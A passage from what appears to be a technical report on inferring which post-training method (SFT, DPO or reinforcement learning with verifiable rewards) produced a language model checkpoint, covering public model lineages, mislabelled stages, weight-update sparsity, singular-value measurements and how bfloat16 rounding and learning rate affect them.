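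O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) released a smaller set of SFT and DPO versions of Pythia, with intermediate checkpoints, for *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a study of how each stage reduces the variety of a model's answers. Each model was trained for one pass over the helpfulness portion of an Anthropic preference dataset. The model card for *pythia 160m helpful dpo* describes it only as Pythia-160M fine-tuned with the original DPO code, so users have to consult the training code to find out whether an SFT stage came first.

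In all of these collections, the training signal comes from human preferences, either directly or through a reward model, so none of them uses RLVR.

### Olmicro

Ai2 designed Olmicro as a modern successor to Pythia. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. All five were trained in the same three stages: pretraining on 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens depending on size, then 100 billion tokens of curated mid-training data, then 100 billion tokens to extend the context length. Four-fifths of the layers are recurrent, carrying a fixed-size summary of earlier text, and the rest use standard attention. A forensic method that works on both Olmicro and ordinary transformers is less likely to depend on one architecture.

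The breaks between stages are useful as negatives. According to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, Ai2 lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of each stage and started the next one from the weights alone, with a fresh optimizer. (The optimizer turns gradients into weight updates and keeps running averages from earlier steps.) Post-training runs usually start the same way. The move from pretraining to mid-training therefore resembles the start of a post-training stage in its restart and change of data, but the loss stays the same. A detector that flagged this move as post-training would be responding to the restart or the new data.

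Ai2 also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models. *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, reports that the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 37.4% to 77.3%. These experiments could have supplied RL-Zero examples at several sizes, but PyTorchKR notes that the release contains only the base models, without the post-trained models or the post-training code. Outsiders have the starting weights and good reason to think reinforcement learning works on them, but they would have to do the training themselves. Small-scale work is feasible, since pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine.

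### Base-and-instruct pairs

The most plentiful public examples are pairs. A developer publishes a base model and a finished "instruct" or "chat" model, and nothing in between. If the recipe was SFT, DPO and RLVR, the difference between the two is a sum:

$$\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}}=\Delta_{\text{SFT}}+\Delta_{\text{DPO}}+\Delta_{\text{RLVR}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in the weights over one stage, and infinitely many combinations of changes add up to the same total. A large change can also make a small one hard to detect from the total length. If the SFT change has length 100 and the RLVR change has length 1 at right angles to it, their sum has length 100.005.

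Pairs are also weakly labelled because developers often describe only part of the recipe. If a report mentions only SFT and "alignment", readers can't tell whether the developer used DPO, PPO or something else. A report's failure to mention reinforcement learning is poor evidence that there was none, so the pair is an unreliable negative example. The "base" label doesn't always mean that a model learned from text alone either. PyTorchKR notes that the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models learned partly from larger teacher models.

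Some developers add an SFT checkpoint between the base and instruct models, which helps. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) assembles seven such lineages to study cooperation between copies of a model in repeated games. Organisations other than Ai2 did the post-training for five of them, including DeepSeekMath, InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade. The third checkpoint in each lineage is labelled "Aligned", whether it was trained with DPO, RLHF or GRPO. That grouping suits a study of cooperation, but a classifier trained on it would learn a category that mixes reinforcement learning with DPO, which doesn't use it.

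Their results also suggest why base-and-instruct pairs mislead when the evidence is behavioural. When the models could see the last 40 rounds of a game instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points in the Aligned models. The measurement separates base models from post-trained ones much better than it separates the post-training methods. A classifier built on such pairs could reach high accuracy from a difference like this while detecting only that some post-training had occurred.

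### What a stage label certifies

Even a careful release can contain clerical errors. The model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* lists the training data as the RL-Zero code dataset, "which consists of coding queries". The method label, RLVR, is unaffected, but a researcher who relied on the card to test whether a detector works equally well on maths and code would put the model in the wrong group. Published repositories can also change after a study has used them, so Kou and colleagues recorded the exact snapshot of every checkpoint they downloaded.

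The harder problems arise when the label is accurate, because mid-training can blur where SFT begins, as it does in OLMo 2. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes the mid-training of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 as teaching new skills from reasoning traces and instructions. If the official SFT stage then changes the model less, a classifier calibrated on older families could miss it. An RL-Zero model may also answer in the style of its mid-training examples, and an output-based classifier may then report an SFT stage that the developer never ran. A weight-based classifier could make the same mistake if the investigator uses a checkpoint from before mid-training as the starting model.

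SFT data written by other models can also carry over habits from reinforcement learning, so a classifier that reads outputs could falsely detect reinforcement learning in a correctly labelled SFT stage. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), researchers built an SFT dataset of 100,000 conversations, about 93% of them synthetic, written with an earlier aligned version of Nemotron-4 340B and with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. In a post on the Olmo 3 release, Lambert notes that many early open reasoning models learned from the outputs of larger ones.

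Weight measurements are less exposed to this error, at least when another model wrote the text. They could run into trouble when the model writes its own SFT data. Suppose a developer samples answers from a model, keeps those that an automatic check accepts, and fine-tunes the same model on them. The first update then points in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

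where $r$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This is also the simplest reinforcement learning update, without the group average that GRPO subtracts. The two procedures separate only as the weights move away from the version that wrote the answers. Researchers call repeated rounds of this procedure expert iteration and often class it as reinforcement learning, while a developer could reasonably label a single round SFT. A classifier that answered "reinforcement learning" would be wrong by the label, though arguably right about the training.

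Merging creates checkpoints that no single training run produced. If a developer averages two models trained from the same start, the result differs from that start by $\tfrac12(\Delta_a+\Delta_b)$, where $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ are the two models' weight changes. When these changes are equally long and at right angles, their average is 71% as long as either one, so a classifier that relies on distance could mistake a merged SFT model for the product of a method that changes the weights less. Merging can also cause a false negative in a test that detects reinforcement learning by its large share of unchanged weights. If two runs each left a random 80% of the weights unchanged, their average would leave about 64% unchanged, before rounding.

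A merged model can also be used in training without appearing in the final weights. In *SALSA*, a variant of RLHF, the reference model in the KL penalty is an average of two SFT models, which lets the trained model move further. An investigator who assumed the reference was an ordinary SFT checkpoint would measure divergence from the wrong model and might conclude that the developer had dropped the penalty.

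Warm starts, in which one branch begins from another branch's checkpoint, have already led researchers to combine stages. Olmo 3's Instruct branch began from the Think SFT checkpoint, but both Kou and colleagues and Liu, Du and colleagues place Instruct SFT directly after the base model. Their method label is still correct, but the change they attribute to one SFT stage comes from two. A classifier calibrated on this example would overestimate how much SFT changes a model and could miss a short SFT run elsewhere. A similar error is possible at the end of the OLMo 2 1B sequence, where Kou and colleagues list a checkpoint called RLVR1 between DPO and the final Instruct model. Subtracting the DPO weights from the Instruct weights therefore combines two rounds of reinforcement learning.

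Cumulative training is the most general of these problems, because the weights reflect every training step but a label describes only the last. The card for *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct SFT mathv00.01*, a model from an independent user, lists SFT as the training method. The name suggests that it started from Ai2's Instruct model, which had already been through SFT, DPO and RLVR, yet the page lists the original OLMo 2 base as its base model. An investigator who compared it with that base could find traces of reinforcement learning and score the finding as a false positive. With a DPO checkpoint, the same comparison would lead to the opposite error if the larger change from SFT dominated, because the classifier would output "SFT" and miss the DPO stage.

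A validation set should therefore record both the method used in each checkpoint's last training stage and all the methods used since the base model. A test of a declared recipe usually concerns the full history. For example, a treaty partner that had promised never to use reinforcement learning would still have broken that promise if it used reinforcement learning and then finished with a round of SFT.

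### Comparisons the public record lacks

No public release appears to contain SFT and RLVR runs from the same base model with matched data, learning rate and compute, and several seeds of each. Without such a release, a researcher whose classifier separates SFT from RLVR cannot rule out that it is detecting a different dataset or a larger update.

SFT and RLVR runs cannot be fully matched. Both can use the same prompts, but in SFT the answers come from a fixed file, while in RLVR the model writes them as it trains. Compute could be matched by number of updates, tokens trained on or total GPU time, much of which RLVR spends generating answers. A practical design would train three branches from one checkpoint, the first with RLVR. The second would use SFT on the correct answers saved from the first, with the same learning rate and number of updates. The third would use SFT on another model's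 answers to the same prompts. Comparing the first two would show the combined effect of the reinforcement learning update and fresh sampling, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of which model wrote the answers.

Two projects come close. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and compares three post-training pipelines at each saved pretraining checkpoint, using GRPO and mathematics problems with checkable answers. *Math-Models* contains a one-billion-parameter model in the OLMo 2 style, saved at 15 points in pretraining from 10.5 billion to 200 billion tokens. Each point has its own SFT checkpoint and GRPO checkpoints saved every 100 steps up to 3,000. However, the SFT data came from NuminaMath and the reinforcement learning prompts from DeepScaleR, so the data changes along with the method.

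Other gaps concern the algorithm, the order of stages and the architecture:

| Missing comparison | Nearest public case | What remains unmatched or absent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO with the same settings | Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1 | Training settings; one released run of each |
| One RLVR stage repeated over several seeds | PPO runs by Huang and colleagues | A learned reward model replaces the automatic check |
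| SFT before reinforcement learning and the same SFT after it | Independent users' SFT runs on finished OLMo 2 models | Data, settings and amount of training |
| The same post-training on a transformer and a hybrid model | Olmo Hybrid, for which Ai2 (2026) announced base, SFT and DPO stages | No reinforcement learning stage in the announcement |

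## Differences between weights before and after training

An investigator who has the checkpoints from before and after a training stage can subtract one from the other. The result has one entry per weight, often billions in total, so researchers summarise it. They count how many weights changed, measure the size and position of the changes, and examine how each weight matrix changed as a whole.

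### From two checkpoints to a few numbers

Most of a transformer's weights are in seven matrices per layer. Attention, which moves information between tokens, uses the query, key, value and output matrices. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, uses the gate, up and down matrices. If $W_0$ is one of these matrices before a training stage and $W_+$ is the same matrix afterwards, the weight difference is $\Delta W=W_+-W_0$.

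Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after:

$$s=\frac{\text{number of positions } (i,j) \text{ where } W_{+,ij}=W_{0,ij}}{\text{number of weights}}$$

A sparsity of 80% means that the training stage left 80% of the weights unchanged, not that the finished model contains more zeros. The size of the change $\Delta W$ relative to the original matrix $W_0$ is $r=\|\Delta W\|_F/\|W_0\|_F$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

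With two runs from the same starting checkpoint, an investigator can also ask whether they changed the same weights. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of changed positions, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap needs a baseline, because two runs that each change many weights will overlap by chance. If the runs change random shares $p$ and $q$ of the weights, their expected overlap is about $pq/(p+q-pq)$. This is 0.43 if each run changes 60% of the weights and 0.11 if each changes 20%.

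The other measurements rely on the singular value decomposition, $W=U\Sigma V^\top$. It splits a matrix into separate routes, each leading from one input pattern (a column of $V$) to one output pattern (a column of $U$). The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of route $i$, with the strongest first. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measure the change in these strengths as

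$$\text{NSS}=\frac{\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the list of singular values and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers. To measure rotation, they take the $k$ leading output patterns before and after training, $U_{0,k}$ and $U_{+,k}$, and compute the principal angles between them:

$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i\big(U_{0,k}^\top U_{+,k}\big)$$

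The angles are all zero if the leading patterns still span the same space. The same formula with $V$ gives the angles for the input side. Comparing groups of directions is safer than comparing them one by one. *ISO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods for RLVR, warns that individual singular vectors are not uniquely defined, because they can flip sign and, when several singular values are nearly equal, the corresponding vectors can rotate among themselves.

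A two-by-two example shows how the measurements differ. Suppose two runs start from the same matrix and each changes one entry by 0.4:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_A=\begin{pmatrix}4.4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0.4\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

| Measurement | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Update sparsity | 75% | 75% |
| Relative size of change | 0.089 | 0.089 |
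| Singular values afterwards | 4.40 and 2.00 | 4.03 and 1.99 |
| NSS | 0.089 | 0.007 |
| Rotation of leading output direction | 0° | 3.7° |
| Rotation of leading input direction | 0° | 7.6° |

The weight changes from runs A and B have the same sparsity and size, but run A strengthens an existing route while run B mostly redirects one. The two runs changed no entries in common, so their Jaccard overlap is zero.

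The size of the update still limits the other measurements. No singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta W$, which is 0.4 in both runs. The sine of the rotation angle can't exceed that number divided by the gap between the singular values on either side of the cut-off. Here the gap is 2, so the sine is at most 0.2 and the angle is at most about 11.5°. A small enough update therefore leaves the singular values nearly unchanged whatever method produced it, and a detector based on them may only be measuring the update's size.

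### Deciding whether a weight has changed

Most recent open models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with seven stored fraction bits. Neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a weight near 0.02 can move only in steps of about 0.00012, and rounding can erase a smaller change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that a single step of reinforcement learning leaves about 99% of weights bit-for-bit identical.

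*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats two stored weights as equal if they differ by at most $10^{-5}$. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance can miss changes to small weights. For example, it counts 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although they are more than 100 bfloat16 steps apart. Their own test allows a difference of at most 0.1% of the larger weight. Any two distinct bfloat16 values differ by more than that, so it counts stored bfloat16 weights as equal only if they are identical.

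When both checkpoints are in bfloat16, the fixed tolerance can count changed weights as unchanged, but never the reverse, and only for weights smaller than about 0.002. The percentages of unchanged weights from Mukherjee and colleagues are therefore upper limits on what an exact test would give. The size of the overestimate depends on the model. When they tightened the tolerance to $10^{-8}$, the figure for DeepSeekMath 7B after GRPO fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%, while the figure for a Mistral model trained with PPO fell from 80.8% to 52.5%.

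The same problem appears between papers. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed tolerance and found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues reported 53.8% for the same checkpoint. A threshold taken from one paper may not work on another paper's numbers.

### How many weights each method changes

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how many weights changed between checkpoints that developers had already published. After SFT, 6–15% of weights were unchanged. The share was 81.4% after the DPO stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 68.5% after GRPO on DeepSeekMath. Six other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained with various preference and reinforcement learning methods, had 76.9% to 96.0% of their weights unchanged. The paper's appendix reports a lower figure, 53.2%, for a Mistral model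 trained with a preference method called ORPO.

The researchers count DPO and related methods as reinforcement learning, which fits their finding that all these methods tend to change few weights. A forensic test, however, must treat DPO separately to match the stage label.

They also ran DPO themselves from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. Two runs that differed only in random seed each left 63.3% of weights unchanged, though two runs are too few to establish how much reruns vary. In Ai2's released DPO checkpoint, which was trained from the same starting weights on the same preference data, 81.4% of weights were unchanged, so the training settings evidently mattered far more than the seed.

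The updates were sparse but nearly full rank. In four models, the average rank of $\Delta W$ (the number of its non-zero singular values) was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. A sparse matrix can have full rank. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix whose only non-zero entries are the 1,000 on its diagonal is 99.9% zeros but has rank 1,000. Rank could help identify low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to each matrix. The difference produced by a rank-32 adapter can't have a rank above 32, at least before rounding. Rank is unlikely to separate reinforcement learning from ordinary SFT, because an update that changes nearly every weight will normally be full rank too.

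Using a stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left a smaller share of weights unchanged than previously reported, but still more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In models of up to 14 billion parameters, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) left 36.3% to 79.9%.

### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using different data and algorithms. In the thirteenth block, the average overlap between runs in which weights changed was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along rows in the query, key and value matrices and down columns in the output matrix.

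To find the cause, the team scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs, then repeated the training. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the scrambled layers but stayed high in the others. The positions of the changed weights therefore depend heavily on the starting weights, so they are poor evidence of the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues' results support this. They compared a DPO run with a run of PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23% expected by chance.

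SFT complicates any test based on overlap because it changes so many weights. If an SFT run changes 97% of them and a reinforcement learning run changes half, their expected overlap is 0.49 even if the runs share no pattern.

Zhu and colleagues did find one difference in where RL and SFT change weights. They reconstructed each matrix from only its largest singular components and called the largest entries of the result its principal weights. RL changed fewer of these than chance would predict, while they report that SFT changes them preferentially. Rounding may explain part of this difference, because bfloat16 values are spaced further apart at larger magnitudes, so a small update is less likely to change a large weight.

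The size of the changes also varies across a model. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct on the same school-level mathematics questions separately with GRPO, which used the model's own answers, and SFT, which used answers written by DeepSeek-R1. Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, especially in the middle layers. SFT made larger changes overall and affected the middle-layer MLPs more.

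The MLP difference may indicate which training method was used, but this experiment can't establish that it does. SFT ran at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and GRPO at $10^{-6}$, because neither worked well at the other's rate. The starting model had also already been through RLVR, and Rajani and colleagues caution that the results still need checking against the variation between random seeds.

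In 7-billion-parameter models, Wu and colleagues found another possible sign of which training method was used. SFT substantially changed the output head, the matrix that converts the final activations into token scores, while reinforcement learning rarely did. Both methods left the normalisation layers almost unchanged.

### Singular values, rotation and size

Published results on singular values seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left the singular values almost identical and barely rotated the leading directions, while SFT changed both much more. But *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports negligible changes to the singular values of query, key and value matrices after both methods. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) studied 29 training stages in eight model families, including OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and also found singular values nearly unchanged after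 both SFT and reinforcement learning.

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of measurement. Qi and colleagues compare the two lists of singular values by cosine similarity, which stays at 1 if every value grows by the same percentage. A uniform 10% increase would score 0.1 on the NSS measure but leave the cosine similarity unchanged. Both papers include the SFT stage of Klear-Reasoner 8B. By Qi and colleagues' figures, that stage changed the weights by 29% of their original size. In an average matrix, one singular value moved by 8.6% of the largest, but the cosine similarity was still 0.99993.

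*ISO* agrees with Zhu and colleagues on rotation. Singular vectors rotated mildly under RLVR, while under SFT many ended up nearly perpendicular to their original directions. The paper presents this only as a qualitative check because it matches singular vectors individually by rank.

The relative size of the change separates the methods better than the singular values do. Qi and colleagues measured relative changes of 0.006 to 0.29 for SFT stages, 0.005 or below for all but two of the reinforcement learning stages, and 0.0003 to 0.007 for three DPO stages. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, the relative change is 0.248 for SFT and 0.002 for DPO and reinforcement learning combined, so SFT accounts for almost all of the difference between the base and finished models.

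The two exceptions, both near 0.08, probably come from using the wrong starting model. Qi and colleagues compare one of them, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, with Qwen3-14B, which Qwen had already post-trained. Zhu and colleagues list its parent as Qwen3-14B-Base and find 68.3% of the weights identical to that model's, which would be very unlikely if that parent were wrong. For the other exception, a web-research agent, Qi and colleagues use the base model as the starting point, while Zhu and colleagues use the post-trained one.

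Qi and colleagues use UniReason as a controlled comparison. The updates in its SFT and reinforcement learning versions appear almost identical in size and direction, so they infer that data and compute matter more than the algorithm. But if the updates are measured from the wrong starting model, both consist mostly of the difference between Qwen's own two checkpoints, and they would look alike regardless of the training that followed.

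Even without those two cases, a rule that identifies SFT by the size of the weight change would have little margin. The smallest SFT change, 0.006, is barely above the largest remaining reinforcement learning change and below Zephyr's DPO change of 0.007. The differences in size may also reflect SFT's typically higher learning rates.

The direction of weight changes has so far added little information. Qi and colleagues compared the change from an SFT stage with the change from the training that followed it in 12 cases, and found the two nearly at right angles. Six of the later changes slightly reversed the SFT change, three slightly extended it, and three were indistinguishable from chance.

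### A threshold classifier worked by hand

Zhu and colleagues did not propose a classifier, but their sparsity results are easy to turn into one. These are the percentages of weights unchanged, in ascending order:

| Method | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|
| SFT (3 models) | 0.6, 2.8, 18.8 |
| RLVR (12 models) | 36.3, 38.4, 45.5, 52.5, 53.8, 61.7, 68.3, 69.5, 79.3, 79.7, 79.9, 91.7 |

Any threshold between 18.8% and 36.3% of weights unchanged separates the two groups. A simple rule based on the midpoint classifies a checkpoint as trained with reinforcement learning if more than about 27.5% of its weights are unchanged.

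The rule classifies all 15 models correctly, but this doesn't test the rule because its cutoff comes from the same 15 models. All of them descend from Qwen, including those that start from DeepSeek's distilled models. Five of the 12 RLVR models share the same starting checkpoint, and three SFT models are too few to show how high an SFT score can go.

Tülu 3, which descends from Llama, provides an outside test of the rule. The SFT stage of its 8-billion-parameter model left 6.8% of weights unchanged, so the rule correctly indicates no reinforcement learning. The DPO stage left 81.4% unchanged, so the rule falsely indicates reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues measured these figures with the looser equality test, but the false positive remains at a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, where the DPO figure is 76.0%, still far above the cutoff.

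Other published measurements, all made with the looser test, produce more errors:

| Training stage | Method | Unchanged | Does the rule report reinforcement learning? | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | Yes, correctly | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 7.7% | No, correctly | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers | SFT | 91.2% | Yes, wrongly | Mukherjee and colleagues |
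| Satori-SFT-7B | SFT | 21.8% | No, correctly | Wu and colleagues |
| MiniMath 1.5B | SFT | 60.4% | Yes, wrongly | Wu and colleagues |

Satori's score falls in the gap between scores in the Qwen table, so a 20% cutoff would have misclassified it. The tolerance may have inflated MiniMath's score. DeepScaleR, which starts from the same checkpoint, dropped about 24 points on the exact test, but a similar drop would still leave MiniMath near 37%, above the cutoff.

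Changing the cutoff can't fix how DPO is classified, because DPO scores don't fall in a distinct range. Zephyr's DPO stage scores about as low as ordinary SFT, and Tülu 3's DPO stage scores higher than most of the reinforcement learning runs.

### Closeness to the model's own outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that update sparsity depends mainly on how close the training text is to what the model would already have written, which could explain most of these errors. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own text, while ordinary SFT usually does not.

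The researchers' best evidence comes from runs that didn't pair the training method with its usual source of text. The SFT run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B used answers sampled from that same model and filtered for correctness, and it left 91.2% of weights unchanged. RAFT++, a form of expert iteration, left 69.4% unchanged. Zephyr's DPO stage used text that the researchers class as unlike the model's own, and it changed nearly every weight. Tülu 3's DPO stage followed SFT on related data, and some of its answers came from the SFT checkpoint itself.

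They also tested the KL penalty, but it had little effect: GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) notes that researchers have since found sparse updates in on-policy distillation too, where the student model also trains on its own answers. A sparsity detector would therefore probably flag a model like Instella-MoE even if its last stage used only distillation.

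In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that separates the loss formula from the source of the answers. They trained LoRA adapters on one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and compared the directions of the resulting updates using cosine, where 1 means that two updates point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

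The weight updates from SFT on all of a teacher's answers and SFT on only the correct ones had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Applying a GRPO-style loss to the same stored answers produced an update whose cosine with the SFT update was about 0.73. When GRPO instead trained on answers the model generated during training, the cosine fell to 0.025. Changing the loss therefore accounted for part of the difference from SFT, and most of the rest came from training on the model's own answers.

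The online run also used a lower learning rate and fewer steps, and it had only one seed. Seeds matter a great deal here because each LoRA adapter starts from random numbers. The cosine between two SFT runs with different seeds was as low as 0.07. Nikolich and colleagues started the methods they compared from the same adapter, but an investigator examining someone else's model could not do this. A near-zero cosine between that model and the investigator's own SFT run would therefore be weak evidence of reinforcement learning.

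When a developer declares "SFT only" but a high share of the weights are unchanged, a reviewer has reason to ask where the training answers came from. The measurement fits the declaration if the developer can show that it fine-tuned the model on the model's own filtered answers. If people or an unrelated model wrote the answers, the developer would need another explanation, such as an unusually low learning rate.

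## How learning rate, number format and run length affect the weight measurements

When the learning rate is low, rounding can leave most of a model's stored weights unchanged even though training adjusted nearly all of them. The number of changes hidden this way depends on settings that a developer can choose separately from the training method.

### How rounding hides an update

Training software usually keeps two copies of the weights. The optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy, and the software rounds that copy to bfloat16 each time the model processes text. Developers normally publish the rounded copy.

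Take a weight of about 0.02. Neighbouring bfloat16 values there are 0.000122 apart, so the stored value changes only after the master copy has moved by about half that, 0.000061. Nearly all developers use a version of the optimizer Adam, which changes each weight by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were ten times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction would both grow tenfold, and the update would stay the same. When the gradient is steady, the fraction is close to 1, so each update is about as large as the learning rate.

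Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of $\eta = 3\times10^{-6}$ for most of the experiments in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. An update of that size moves the weight about a twentieth of the way to the threshold, so the stored value first changes after 21 updates in the same direction. (Their shortcut, which sets the threshold at the weight divided by 256, gives 0.00008 and 26 updates.) Updates seldom all point the same way. If each moved the weight up or down at random, the typical distance after $n$ updates would be $\eta\sqrt{n}$, and reaching the threshold would take about 410 updates.

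The same arithmetic gives very different answers at the learning rates of published training stages:

| Learning rate | Used for | Updates needed, all in one direction | Updates needed, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | SFT, Instella-MoE | 1 | 1 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | SFT, Tülu 3 8B | 13 | about 150 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | GRPO, Miahi and Belilovsky | 21 | about 410 |
| $10^{-6}$ | Reinforcement learning, Instella-MoE | 62 | about 3,700 |
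| $5\times10^{-7}$ | DPO, Tülu 3 8B | 123 | about 15,000 |
| $8\times10^{-8}$ | DPO, Instella-MoE | 763 | about 580,000 |

Smaller weights change sooner than larger ones. If a developer trains without a 32-bit copy of the weights, updates below the threshold don't accumulate. A weight of 0.02 would then keep its value through the run at every learning rate in the table except the highest.

### Dense gradients and sparse checkpoints

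Miahi and Belilovsky trained five instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They ran GRPO for 400 steps on each model and repeated each run with four random seeds. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change. By the divide-by-256 shortcut, a single update of $3\times10^{-6}$ changes only weights smaller than about 0.00077. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models were larger than that.

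*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number format affects the share of weights that change during GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At an average step, more than 99% of the weights changed in 32-bit format, compared with 2.4% in FP16 (ten fraction bits), 0.6% in bfloat16 (seven fraction bits) and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar finding from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) that most of the sparsity disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits, although the model performs no better.

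An investigator should therefore convert both checkpoints to the same format before counting changed weights. If one is in 32-bit and the other in bfloat16, this means rounding the 32-bit weights to bfloat16, because the small changes that rounding removed from a published bfloat16 checkpoint can't be recovered.

Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main control on sparsity and found that raising it reduced the share of unchanged weights. Within each run, this share also dipped as the learning rate climbed from zero over the first 20 steps, then recovered once the rate levelled off. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in their reinforcement learning runs until updates that rounding had hidden became large enough to change the stored weights, and the sparsity largely disappeared.

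The share of weights left unchanged is 99% per step, but Zhu and colleagues found only 36–80% over most complete RLVR stages, because small changes build up. They build up slowly, however. If a random 1% of weights changed at each step, more than a quarter would differ after 32 steps, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 3% did. Some weights near a rounding boundary probably flip back and forth, and the same weights tend to change repeatedly. In the run that Hu and colleagues tracked, roughly three-quarters of the weights that changed at the tenth step had already changed at an earlier one.

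### Whether rounding is the whole explanation

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparse but deny that it explains where the visible changes fall. Their training software keeps the optimizer's running averages and gradient sums in 32 bits, so rounding to bfloat16 doesn't affect how it calculates updates. They argue that the starting model influences which weights reinforcement learning changes most, and that rounding hides the smaller updates elsewhere.

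To test this, they let reinforcement learning change only selected weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Updating the small weights and those outside the principal set, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced an ordinary run. Restricting training to the principal half gave the worst result. This fits their theory, but rounding could also explain it, because principal weights tend to be large and so change less readily. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit weights throughout would distinguish the two explanations.

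Zhang and colleagues propose an account of location that doesn't depend on rounding. For each weight $\theta_i$ they calculate the diagonal Fisher information,

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_i\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x))^2\big]$$

where $\partial_i$ is the derivative with respect to $\theta_i$ and the average runs over the model's own answers. It measures how strongly the probabilities of those answers respond to a small change in that weight. They prove that the average gradient for the weight can't exceed $\sqrt{F_i}$ multiplied by a factor that depends on the training signal. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47% of the top 1% by gradient size before training began. Training only the top 5% recovered almost 99% of the improvement from training every weight.

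The Fisher calculation uses no reward or teacher, so if it predicts which weights change, a map of those changes describes the starting model more than the training method. Its link to sparsity is indirect, though, because Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size. A weight with small but steady gradients would still move by about the learning rate at each step.

### Learning rate and stage go together

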